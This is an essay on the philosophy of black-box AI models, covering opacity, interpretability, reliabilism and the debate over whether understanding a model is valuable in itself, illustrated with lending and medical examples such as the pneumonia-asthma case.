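# Whether understanding a black-box model matters in itself or only as a means

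## What a black box is, and what it means to value understanding in itself

In artificial intelligence, a black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis, bail or a job. The engineers who built a model often cannot explain its outputs any better than the people it affects. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault. Some hold that a reliable model needs no further defence. Others think that people must be able to follow a model to get good results from it, or that the people a decision affects are owed an explanation of it. A few hold that understanding is worth having for its own sake.

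One case illustrates most of the disagreement. A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank takes her income, her debts, the age of her accounts and her record of late payments, adds several hundred items from its own files, and feeds everything into a neural network, a model made of many simple arithmetical units joined by adjustable weights. The network estimates the chance that she will repay, and the bank refuses her because the estimate is below its cut-off. When she asks why, neither the loan officer nor the team that trained the network knows. The team can show her that the model has predicted repayment well in the past, and can even show her every number in it, but cannot tell her what in her application led to the refusal.

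The case is invented, and real lenders have sometimes deliberately avoided black-box models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. FICO cites interpretability as a reason.

### Opacity, secrecy and complexity

A model is a black box when it is opaque, and opacity has several sources. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three: secrets kept by a company or state, people's lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine learning. Any of these could keep the applicant from getting an answer, but the remedies differ. A court could order the bank to publish scoring rules it was hiding, and the applicant could hire a statistician to explain rules she could not read. Neither step would help with the neural network,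 because publishing the weights would only give her the same mass of numbers that the bank's own engineers already cannot understand. For this reason, Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, and quotes Burrell's description of the remaining source as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale.

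Models are often both secret and complex. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, describes a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Still, the dispute over whether understanding matters in itself is chiefly about complexity, since secrecy raises a separate question about who may withhold what from whom. "Opacity" here therefore means opacity from complexity unless otherwise noted.

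Most philosophers start from a definition that Humphreys (2009) developed for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of the process, meaning every element that bears on what X can know or justify by means of it. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all these elements. Opacity is therefore relative to an agent and a time. A bank's secret scoring rules are opaque to the applicant but not to the bank, and they stop being opaque to the applicant once she has read and understood them. The neural network is opaque to everybody, and essentially opaque if it is too complex for any human mind to take in.

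Humphreys thought that most simulations were essentially opaque because their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. Creel objects that speed does not make a computation opaque, since even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet anyone can inspect the record afterwards. Creel instead attributes the opacity to size and complexity, because checking every step of a large program could take longer than a lifetime. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not arise from the limits of the person at all.

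Much also depends on what "epistemically relevant" means, which Humphreys deliberately leaves open. One reader of a mathematical proof needs a step spelled out that another finds trivial, and philosophers of science have long argued over whether the user of an instrument must know what happens inside it to trust its readings. In the loan case, if the bank only needs to know how many of its customers will repay, perhaps the model's track record is relevant and the weights are not. If the applicant needs to know whether her refusal was a mistake, the track record will not help her much. Humphreys's definition does not specify which of these needs should count.

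### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

Black boxes are usually said to lack "interpretability", but Lipton found that researchers claimed it for their models without defining it. He sorted their meanings into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation gives further information after the model has produced an output, and may not show how the model works.

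Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts, or its training. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. Suppose the bank replaced its network with a sheet that awards points for income, debt, age of accounts and late payments. The loan officer could score the applicant by hand. But simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A sheet with nine thousand lines would take the officer too long to work through, and Lipton concludes that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep enough tree.

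A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. The line for late payments on the points sheet has such a meaning, because it gives the number of points subtracted for each late payment. A weight between two units deep inside the network usually has no meaning that a banker would recognise. Lipton warns that even parameters that look meaningful can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The points sheet could mislead a reader in the same way, for example if having many open accounts lowered the score on one version of the sheet and raised it on another that also counted total debt.

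Algorithmic transparency, as Lipton uses the term, is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would succeed on a new problem. Such guarantees matter little to the applicant, though they might matter to a bank that retrains its model every month. An interpretable model, in the sense that would help her, is built so that a person can follow how it reaches its outputs, which requires simulatability or at least decomposability.

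Post-hoc explanations leave the network in place. The bank might train another model to write a sentence of reasons, or chart the inputs whose changes would most affect the output. It might fit a simple linear model that imitates the network only for applications very similar to this one, or show the applicant the past borrowers whom the network treats as most similar to her. Lipton says the advantage is that the bank gives up no predictive accuracy. But an explanation can be plausible and still misdescribe the model. He cites a system that learned to produce verbal explanations by copying those of human players, which need not match how the system chose its moves. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches the way the model reached its output, and a letter citing "insufficient credit history" might have very little fidelity.

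A human loan officer has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the points sheet. Lipton (2017) observes in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that people can explain what they do by drawing on a broad knowledge of how the world works, but nobody can step through the workings of their brains. A small linear model is simple enough to inspect, but it contains no account of what in the world makes its predictions come true.

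Arguably, the refusal already has an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, go through four standard accounts of scientific explanation and argue that complexity defeats none of them. On the oldest account, to explain an event is to deduce it from facts together with at least one law. Adding premises makes the deduction longer and harder to take in, but no less valid. In the loan case, the bank has the applicant's data and a full description of how the network computes, and the refusal follows from these by arithmetic. On their view, complexity does destroy understanding. This notion of explanation is thin, and the applicant would be right to find it unhelpful, but it does show what is missing, since the bank has all the information but nobody who understands it.

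### Functional, structural and run transparency

A person can know how a model works in one sense but not in others. Creel distinguishes these senses by the level at which someone looks at a computer system.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. A machine-learning system involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. The bank's engineers know the training algorithm because they chose it, but they don't know the lending rule it produced, which is what the applicant is asking about.

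Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. The bank could know its points system by heart and still not notice that its software reads a blank income field as zero. In a real example Creel gives from cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and discovered coding errors that their field had not known about. Tracing the parts is less informative in a neural network, where an engineer with access to the weights can follow the applicant's data through every unit and still not know how much each unit contributed or why the whole arrangement works. Creel also uses this point to argue against simulatability, since a person can step through one calculation from start to finish without understanding the model.

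Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Creel's hardware example is balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory and corrupt the measurements. The applicant's problem might be more ordinary, such as a stranger's default recorded in her file. Studying the lending rule or the code would not reveal this error, and the bank could find and correct it without knowing anything about the rule. Creel also includes skewed data under run transparency, giving the example of scores that predict reoffending from arrest records in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. A network trained on decades of a bank's past lending could pick up a similar skew.

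The request to "make the model transparent" is therefore ambiguous. An applicant who suspects an error in her file needs to know about the run that processed it, but if she wants to know what the bank counts against people like her, she needs to know the function.

### Causes, motives and justifications

Her question "why?" is also ambiguous in another way. Vredenburgh distinguishes three kinds of explanation of an action. An intentional explanation gives the reasons on which the agent acted. A causal explanation gives what caused the action, which need not be a reason. For example, if Aruna falls ill and so fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport, the illness is a physical cause, not a motive. A normative explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of the action, and so bears on whether it was justified.

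If a human officer had refused the loan, an intentional explanation would give the officer's reasoning, perhaps that the applicant had already borrowed too much. The network probably has no such reasoning to report. Lipton describes such a model as software that does not know what a loan is. The bank's reasons for using the network concern costs and default rates in general, not this applicant.

A causal explanation of the refusal might show that her debt-to-income ratio pulled the estimate below the cut-off. Vredenburgh is more interested in causal explanations that combine the bank's rule with general facts about what leads people to repay or default. The applicant could use such an explanation to work out what to change, whereas the exact causal history of one decision might not help her do that. A normative explanation would give the bank's justification for counting debt against borrowers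 at all, and for refusing someone in her position.

A complete causal account might show that the bank refused the applicant because of her postcode, which would explain the refusal without justifying it. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about employers who check credit scores. A job applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her score is still poorly placed to object, because she is unlikely to know that the employer used the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. Conversely, the bank might offer the network's accuracy as its justification for the refusal even though nobody can say what caused it. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether the applicant should accept that kind of justification.

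### Ends, means and parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces intrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Understanding the refusal is good for the applicant because she can then appeal, and appealing is good because the bank will correct its mistake and lend her money that she would in fact repay. The questions have to end with something that is good, but not for the sake of anything further. Understanding is valuable in itself if somebody can reasonably stop there, and only instrumentally valuable if it is good solely because it leads to something else. The philosopher William Frankena's well-known list of intrinsic goods includes knowledge, understanding and wisdom alongside pleasure, friendship and freedom, but it takes much more argument to get from the value of understanding the world to the value of understanding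 a bank's credit model.

Korsgaard (2012) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness*, a paper from 1983, that the traditional contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value conflates two distinctions. The first is between ends and means. People value some things for their own sakes and others for what they lead to. The second is between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. A thing is intrinsically good in this strict sense if its value depends only on its internal properties, and extrinsically good if its value depends on its relations to other things. A thing can therefore be valuable as an end but only extrinsically good. The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, for example, may be worth treasuring for its own sake, but only because of that use. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) take up the general claim that some things have final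 value (value as ends) without having intrinsic value.

Being understood by somebody is a relation between a lending model and a person, not an internal property of the model. So if opacity is a fault in a model "in itself", the value that the model lacks cannot be intrinsic in the strict sense, though it might still be final. Alternatively, the value might belong to the whole state of affairs in which a person understands the model, rather than to the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the traditional phrase "intrinsic value" for value as an end, without settling whether such value must rest on internal properties. The debate about AI is easiest to follow on that usage.

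A third possibility, between means and ends, is constitutive value, which something has if it is valuable as part of a valuable whole. Being heard, for example, is part of what a fair trial consists in, rather than a cause of its fairness. It may also have instrumental value if it helps the court reach the right verdict. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, allows for something like this by distinguishing whether we value a thing for its own sake from whether it is of ultimate concern or instead contributes value to something larger. Understanding a bank's refusal might likewise be part of being treated fairly by the bank.

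### The isolation test

The English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing is good in itself by imagining that it existed "in absolute isolation" and judging whether its existence would be good. He used this test against the view that only pleasure is good. Someone who holds that view has to prefer a world that contains only pleasure to a world with very slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty, and Moore found that preference absurd.

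Moore's version does not suit lending models, because nobody can understand a model in a world that contains neither people nor models. A workable version compares two situations that differ only in whether someone understands the model, with every effect of understanding held fixed, to see whether understanding still adds anything of value. Korsgaard suggests that people value some things, such as beautifully enamelled frying pans, for their own sakes but only on condition that they are useful. Moore's original test might wrongly count a pan alone in the universe as worthless, because it is useful to nobody. Holding the effects fixed avoids this problem, because the condition can still be met.

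Suppose Bank A uses the points sheet to decide who gets a loan, Bank B uses the neural network, and the two models agree on every application anyone could submit, so they also make the same mistakes. Staff and customers at Bank A can follow the sheet, but nobody can follow the network. Suppose also that nobody at Bank B knows the points sheet exists, because anyone who knew that the two models always agree could learn the network's lending rule by reading the sheet.

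Most people would probably rather deal with Bank A, but that preference doesn't yet show that understanding matters in itself, because applicants can get better results at Bank A even if both models give the same outputs for the same inputs. Suppose both models reject our applicant because of a late payment that belongs to somebody else. At Bank A she sees that late payments lower her score, checks the entry, has it removed, and is approved. At Bank B the error stays on her record. Or suppose the record is correct. At Bank A she can see that paying off one card would raise her score enough for approval, and she comes back in six months. At Bank B she has to guess what to change. These benefits of understanding are instrumental.

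Understanding can also do harm. Lipton points out that borrowers who know how a credit score works can raise it without becoming any more able to repay, for instance by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. Another effect of understanding a model might be that a person feels more at ease with it, which Lipton notes could happen even if the understanding served no obvious purpose.

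The comparison works only if all of this is equal. Bank B needs an auditor who catches the same wrong entries, and its customers must make the same successful second applications, game the score to the same extent and feel just as content. But if an adviser at Bank B tells an applicant that paying off her card will work, the applicant has learned something about how the bank decides, and with enough such advice Bank B's customers would come to understand the network. It is safer to imagine that they happen to pay off the same cards for unrelated reasons. That makes the story rather artificial, so intuitions about it may deserve less trust than usual.

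The only remaining difference is that people at Bank A understand why the bank decides as it does, and people at Bank B do not. Philosophers disagree about whether Bank A is still better. Those who think it is believe that understanding has value beyond its effects, while those who consider the banks equally good believe that its value is only instrumental.

Even if Bank A is judged better, understanding might be valuable in itself or only as a part of fair treatment, which would give it constitutive value. If treating a borrower fairly includes enabling her to understand why the bank refused her, the bank can't take away that understanding and still treat her fairly, just as a court can't gag a defendant and still hold a fair trial. Bank A would then be better because it treats borrowers fairly, and understanding a model that decided nothing about anyone might have no value.

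## The view that reliability is enough

Some philosophers think that if a black-box model works, a bank or hospital needs no further justification for using it. On this view, people need good evidence that the model is accurate in the conditions where they use it. An explanation may be welcome, but the lack of one is no reason to reject the model. If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than one people can follow, they should use the opaque model. Defenders usually argue from medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and doctors have long relied on things they cannot explain.

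### London's argument from medicine

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Alex John London (2019). Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reads it as an argument about outcomes: doctors have a duty to prevent harm, and less accurate systems harm patients, so accuracy should come before explainability. London argues for this from three premises.

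One argument for this view is that doctors routinely use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it does so is still uncertain. Doctors may also be unable to explain their individual judgements fully, as when they draw on experience to adapt a trial result to a patient older or sicker than those in the trial.

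The second premise is that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than theory. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers have a nearly complete theory of loads and materials, so their explanation of why a bridge will stand is good evidence that it will. Medical explanations are often no more than plausible. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval,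 although there is usually a theory of why each should work.

The third premise is that a less accurate diagnostic tool misses some illnesses and leads to unnecessary tests for some healthy people. If doctors choose the less accurate tool because they can explain it, its extra errors harm patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

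With that "unless", London leaves open that understanding a model could help patients, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever would give up accuracy for it. His argument also covers only fields where causal knowledge is poor, so it doesn't support using an opaque model of bridge loads. Its implications for lending are less clear. Nobody has a good causal theory of who repays, so the second premise may apply. The third applies less well, because an accurate diagnosis mainly benefits the patient, whereas an accurate credit model mainly benefits the bank.

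The comparison with aspirin and lithium also sets a demanding standard. Doctors were entitled to prescribe these drugs because there was evidence of how they affected patients. A network that matches the labels on a set of stored scans does not yet have such evidence. London accepts this and wants trials that compare a model with current care on outcomes that matter to patients. He would also restrict each model to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate.

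### A screening example

Suppose that a health service screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. An opaque test would find 95 of the 100, and an interpretable test would find 88. Each test would also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. If the service picks the interpretable test, it sends seven more ill people home with an all-clear, without reducing the number of false alarms. It is hard to see how the service could justify that choice to those seven people, and its doctors' preference for a test they could follow does not seem a good enough reason.

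A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the two tests. The opaque test classifies 9,500 people correctly and the interpretable one 9,493, or 95.0% against 94.9%. A useless test that declared everyone healthy would classify 9,900 correctly, more than either. London's argument therefore has to be about sensitivity (the share of ill people a test finds) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), taken separately.

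The verdict in this example could change if doctors used their understanding of the interpretable test to correct its errors. If they spotted eight of the twelve patients it missed, without adding false alarms, they would find 96 and do better than the opaque test. If instead they could safely rule out 200 of the false alarms, the service would have to weigh seven more missed illnesses against 200 people spared further tests. London can accept either result, provided somebody demonstrates the gain. The example assumes that the interpretable test is less sensitive, which need not be true of real models.

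### Reliability and justified belief

A second argument concerns what people are entitled to believe. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) describes an imaginary black box called dose-AI. If dose-AI calculates a dose of chemotherapy and nobody can retrace the calculation, is the doctor justified in believing that the dose is right?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of process reliabilism suggests that she can be. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. People get justified beliefs from their eyesight without knowing any optics. Internalists, by contrast, hold that justification depends on reasons the believer can access.

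One correct result does not make a process reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, its next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes reliability as a propensity. A reliable algorithm would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than having done so in the past.

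Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism to answer a sceptical worry about computer simulations. They interpret Humphreys's "epistemically relevant elements" as the steps of a justification. A simulation has far more steps than anyone could check, so if scientists must check every step before believing a result, they are not justified in believing most simulation results. Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. On their account, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. Durán and Jongsma apply this to medical AI, so the doctor may believe that the dose is right because dose-AI is reliable.

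Computational reliabilism is stricter than Goldman's theory in one respect. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, even if the believer has no evidence that it is. A doctor who used an untested system that happened to be excellent would then be justified in believing its outputs, which seems too lenient for a hospital. Durán and Formanek add that researchers must be able to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to judge whether a simulation is reliable. Those methods may rest on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

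Durán and Jongsma make a similar regress argument against people who demand transparency. Suppose that a second algorithm produces a heat map showing which parts of a mole led the first algorithm to call it a melanoma. The doctor now needs a reason to think that the heat map accurately shows what the first algorithm relied on, and the second algorithm may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to many post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to an interpretable model such as the bank's points sheet, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. The reliabilist's own chain also has no known end, so the regress gives little reason to prefer reliabilism.

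### Reliability indicators

Computational reliabilists give the name "reliability indicators" to the things that count as evidence that an algorithm is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence for simulations:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
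- Robustness analysis, which asks whether differently built models agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and another built on movements between populations. Agreement makes it less likely that a result comes from one model's simplifications.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations of the same techniques.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

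Durán's later account has three types of indicator of reliability. The first, technical performance, includes accuracy and error rates, how the developers collected their data, and how they test and maintain the system. His example of failure on this type is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software properly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. The second type, scientific practice, concerns whether the algorithm draws on established concepts and theories and on experts' knowledge of the field. The third type is social and includes debate among researchers and attempts to replicate the results.

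Durán illustrates the last two types with BenevolentAI, a system that used existing knowledge about how genes, diseases and drugs are related to search biomedical data, and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would endanger patients with already impaired immune systems. The team that proposed the drug largely accepted the concern, and research continued. Durán counts this debate as part of the evidence about when to believe the system.

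No single indicator is decisive, and Durán leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma likewise tell their critics that the list is open to additions and that they never meant to rank its items. Two hospitals could therefore agree on every fact about dose-AI and still disagree about whether it is reliable enough to believe. This is a gap in a theory of when belief is justified, although hospitals make similar judgement calls about drugs and laboratory tests.

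The role of transparency in this view is also unclear. Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but they also call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out this apparent conflict in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. The view is more coherent if transparency is one helpful indicator among others, and stronger evidence of other kinds can make up for its absence.

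### A face classifier that scores well and still fails

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Of their more than 1,850 photos, about 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that if someone drew one photo at random from each group, the network would give the "criminal" photo the higher score about 95% of the time. Durán mistakenly takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly.

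Wu and Zhang also checked that the network had not just fitted noise. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. So the network had probably found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

Durán nevertheless argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of this network's output, however well it scores. The network does well on some technical indicators but badly on scientific practice. Who counts as a criminal depends on the law, and researchers have extensively studied the social and psychological causes of crime. The network uses none of this knowledge, only the shapes of faces. Durán thinks that psychologists and legal officers should have been involved in building it.

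The verdict is surely right, and it shows that reliability requires more than a high test score. But Durán's reasoning is hard to reconcile with his own definition of a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. If the network sorted faces correctly wherever people used it, it would meet that definition with or without a theory of crime. Someone who defends lithium on the basis of its results can't easily require a theory here.

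A better reason for rejecting the network is that, given what people know about crime, its score is very unlikely to hold up on other photos. The two groups of photos could differ in ways that have nothing to do with crime, and Durán himself doubts that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more diverse set. On this reading, the missing theory is evidence that the network is unreliable. This reading also fits what Durán says about a hypothetical version of BenevolentAI that only looks for patterns in data. He thinks researchers should not believe its proposals at face value but could come to believe them after clinical trials. A critic can reach this verdict on the face classifier without following its calculations, just by knowing that it predicts criminality from faces.

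### Krishnan's three replies

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan examined three reasons for demanding explanations and argued that each can be met in other ways. As Buijsman summarises her, the first reason is that decision-makers need explanations in order to be justified in believing a model's outputs. Krishnan replies, as a reliabilist would, that a sufficiently reliable process provides the justification.

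The second reason is that explanations may be needed to detect discrimination. Krishnan replies that the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal bias, and that developers have techniques for correcting it that do not require an interpretable model. Suppose that among applicants who would repay, the bank's network rejects 20% of women and 10% of men. An auditor with the right records could discover this without examining how the network works. An explanation might not even reveal the disparity. If the network never receives the applicant's sex but uses other data correlated with it, sex would not appear in a list of reasons for refusal. However, the statistics cannot show whether a particular woman would have got the loan had she been a man, which may be what she wants to know.

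The third reason is that people need some way to reconcile their judgement with the model's when the two conflict. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the model considered. If a patient mentions a drug that is missing from her record, her doctor can tell that the model did not consider it and can give the model's advice less weight. This seems right, but it is less useful when the doctor and the model have the same information and still disagree. Buijsman doubts the proposal because showing people how much each feature mattered has done little to improve their decisions in experiments.

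A reliabilist could say that when the doctor and the model disagree, the doctor should defer to whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet resolve such conflicts. Suppose that, in judging whether a patient is ill, the model is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 14% of cases: the model alone is right in 9.5% of all cases, and the doctor alone in 4.5%. A doctor who always defers will do better than one who never does, but she will give up a correct judgement in about a third of their disagreements. If she could tell which disagreements those were, the pair would be right 99.5% of the time. She cannot identify them from overall reliability figures, and an explanation of the model's output might or might not help her do so.

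### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma accept the objection that a doctor can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When it predicts a raised risk, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups believe the prediction, and both think they are putting safety first.

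The doctors differ over how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the baby's risk of infection, and suppose that leaving an infection untreated is *r* times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly. Treating now does less expected harm than waiting if *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *r*). A doctor who thinks an untreated infection is 19 times as bad will treat at any risk above 5%, while one who thinks it is four times as bad will wait until the risk passes 20%. If the algorithm puts the risk at 10%, the first doctor will treat and the second will wait.

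So reliability is not enough to settle what to do, but that doesn't mean the doctors need an explanation of the algorithm. Knowing how it arrived at 10% would not tell them how to weigh an infection against side effects. They need to make that judgement themselves, ideally with the parents. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a restatement of the view, makes the suitably modest claim that a reliable process gives people a reason, which other considerations can defeat, to treat its outputs as admissible inputs to action and further deliberation.

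The objection is more serious when the model itself recommends a treatment. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on judgements about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither the doctor nor the patient can see what those judgements are. The patient might then agree to a treatment that reflects priorities she doesn't share. Even a diagnosis can involve hidden judgements about what counts as a healthy or normal body.

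Durán and Jongsma answer that the threat to the patient's autonomy is a lack of choice rather than opacity. They want systems to rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, so that the doctor and patient can discuss them. This works if people know what the ranking is based on. Suppose the developers trained the model to rank treatments by expected survival. A patient who cares more about avoiding pain can allow for that once someone tells her, without following the network's calculations. But if the developers trained it to imitate what oncologists prescribed in the past, the ranking reflects those doctors' attitudes to pain and survival, and nobody can say what they were. In that case Véliz and colleagues have a strong point. The reliabilist's best response is probably to have the model predict the effects of each treatment and let people make the recommendation.

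Defenders of reliability also disagree about what it justifies. Durán and Jongsma claim only that it justifies belief, and say that acting on a result takes further moral deliberation. London draws a conclusion about what hospitals should do, which requires the additional moral premise that hospitals should choose whatever leads to the best outcomes for patients. Buijsman compares this kind of reasoning with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, illustrated by a criminal trial. On Buijsman's reading, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Someone who thinks that a defendant is also owed a hearing, even when it would not change the verdict, will not accept London's premise.

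### When the population changes

Another objection is that a model that is reliable in one place and time may not be reliable in another. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that estimates how severe a patient's cancer is. One postcode has a toxic factory, so the algorithm correctly favours a more serious diagnosis when a scan from that area is unclear. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the algorithm still favours the more serious diagnosis, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone.

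Durán accepts that algorithms may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He credits it with success in the United States, although he notes reports that many of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgements. A hospital in Copenhagen therefore could not simply rely on the system's American record, even though the disagreement does not show whether the system or the doctors were right.

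The natural reply is to keep testing. London asks developers to validate models on data from varied settings, find out where they become inaccurate, and audit them as conditions change. This would catch many failures, but it takes time. Suppose that 100 patients a year come from the factory's postcode and that the share with severe cancer falls from 10% to 5% after it closes. In the first year an auditor would expect five severe cases instead of ten. A count that low would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if nothing had changed, so a careful auditor might wait for a second year of data. The overtreatment makes the error harder to detect, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the problem.

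Retraining the model on recent patients might correct the error, but the new model would have no track record. Véliz and colleagues see this as a difference between black boxes and aspirin. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, so evidence about it accumulates, while many algorithms change as they take in new data.

An interpretable model would have an advantage here. If the cancer model were a points sheet with a line for the postcode, a doctor who read about the closure in the newspaper could question that line the same day, before any patient had unnecessary surgery. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly treats opacity as a problem insofar as it threatens a model's ability to generalise or gets in the way of good decisions by doctors and machines together. A reliabilist can accept this, since the points sheet's only advantage here is that it makes errors easier to foresee.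 Still, two models with identical test scores can differ in how safe they are to keep using because people can follow only one of them.

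## The view that interpretability is needed to get good results

Many people who want interpretable models agree with London that results are what matter, but think he is wrong about how to get them. A model can do well in testing and still cause harm in use. People who understand the model can better foresee the harm, correct its mistakes and judge when to ignore its advice. On this view, understanding matters only as a means to good results, but it is hard to replace. Lipton similarly traces most calls for interpretability to cases where a good score on test data does not guarantee what people want from the model in practice.

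### Right for the wrong reasons

The standard example is a project from the mid-1990s on predicting which pneumonia patients would die. With good predictions, hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the project's two datasets, the area under the ROC curve was 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression.

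The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died.

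A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home asthmatic patients who had been surviving because hospitals admitted them. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of all pneumonia patients. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk fits the records. It would also pass a test on new patients, because hospitals had sent those asthmatic patients to intensive care too. The error would show only after doctors acted on the model and asthmatic patients began to die at home.

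The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule because a weaker method had, though nobody found the rule in the networks themselves. They knew of ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have rated pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

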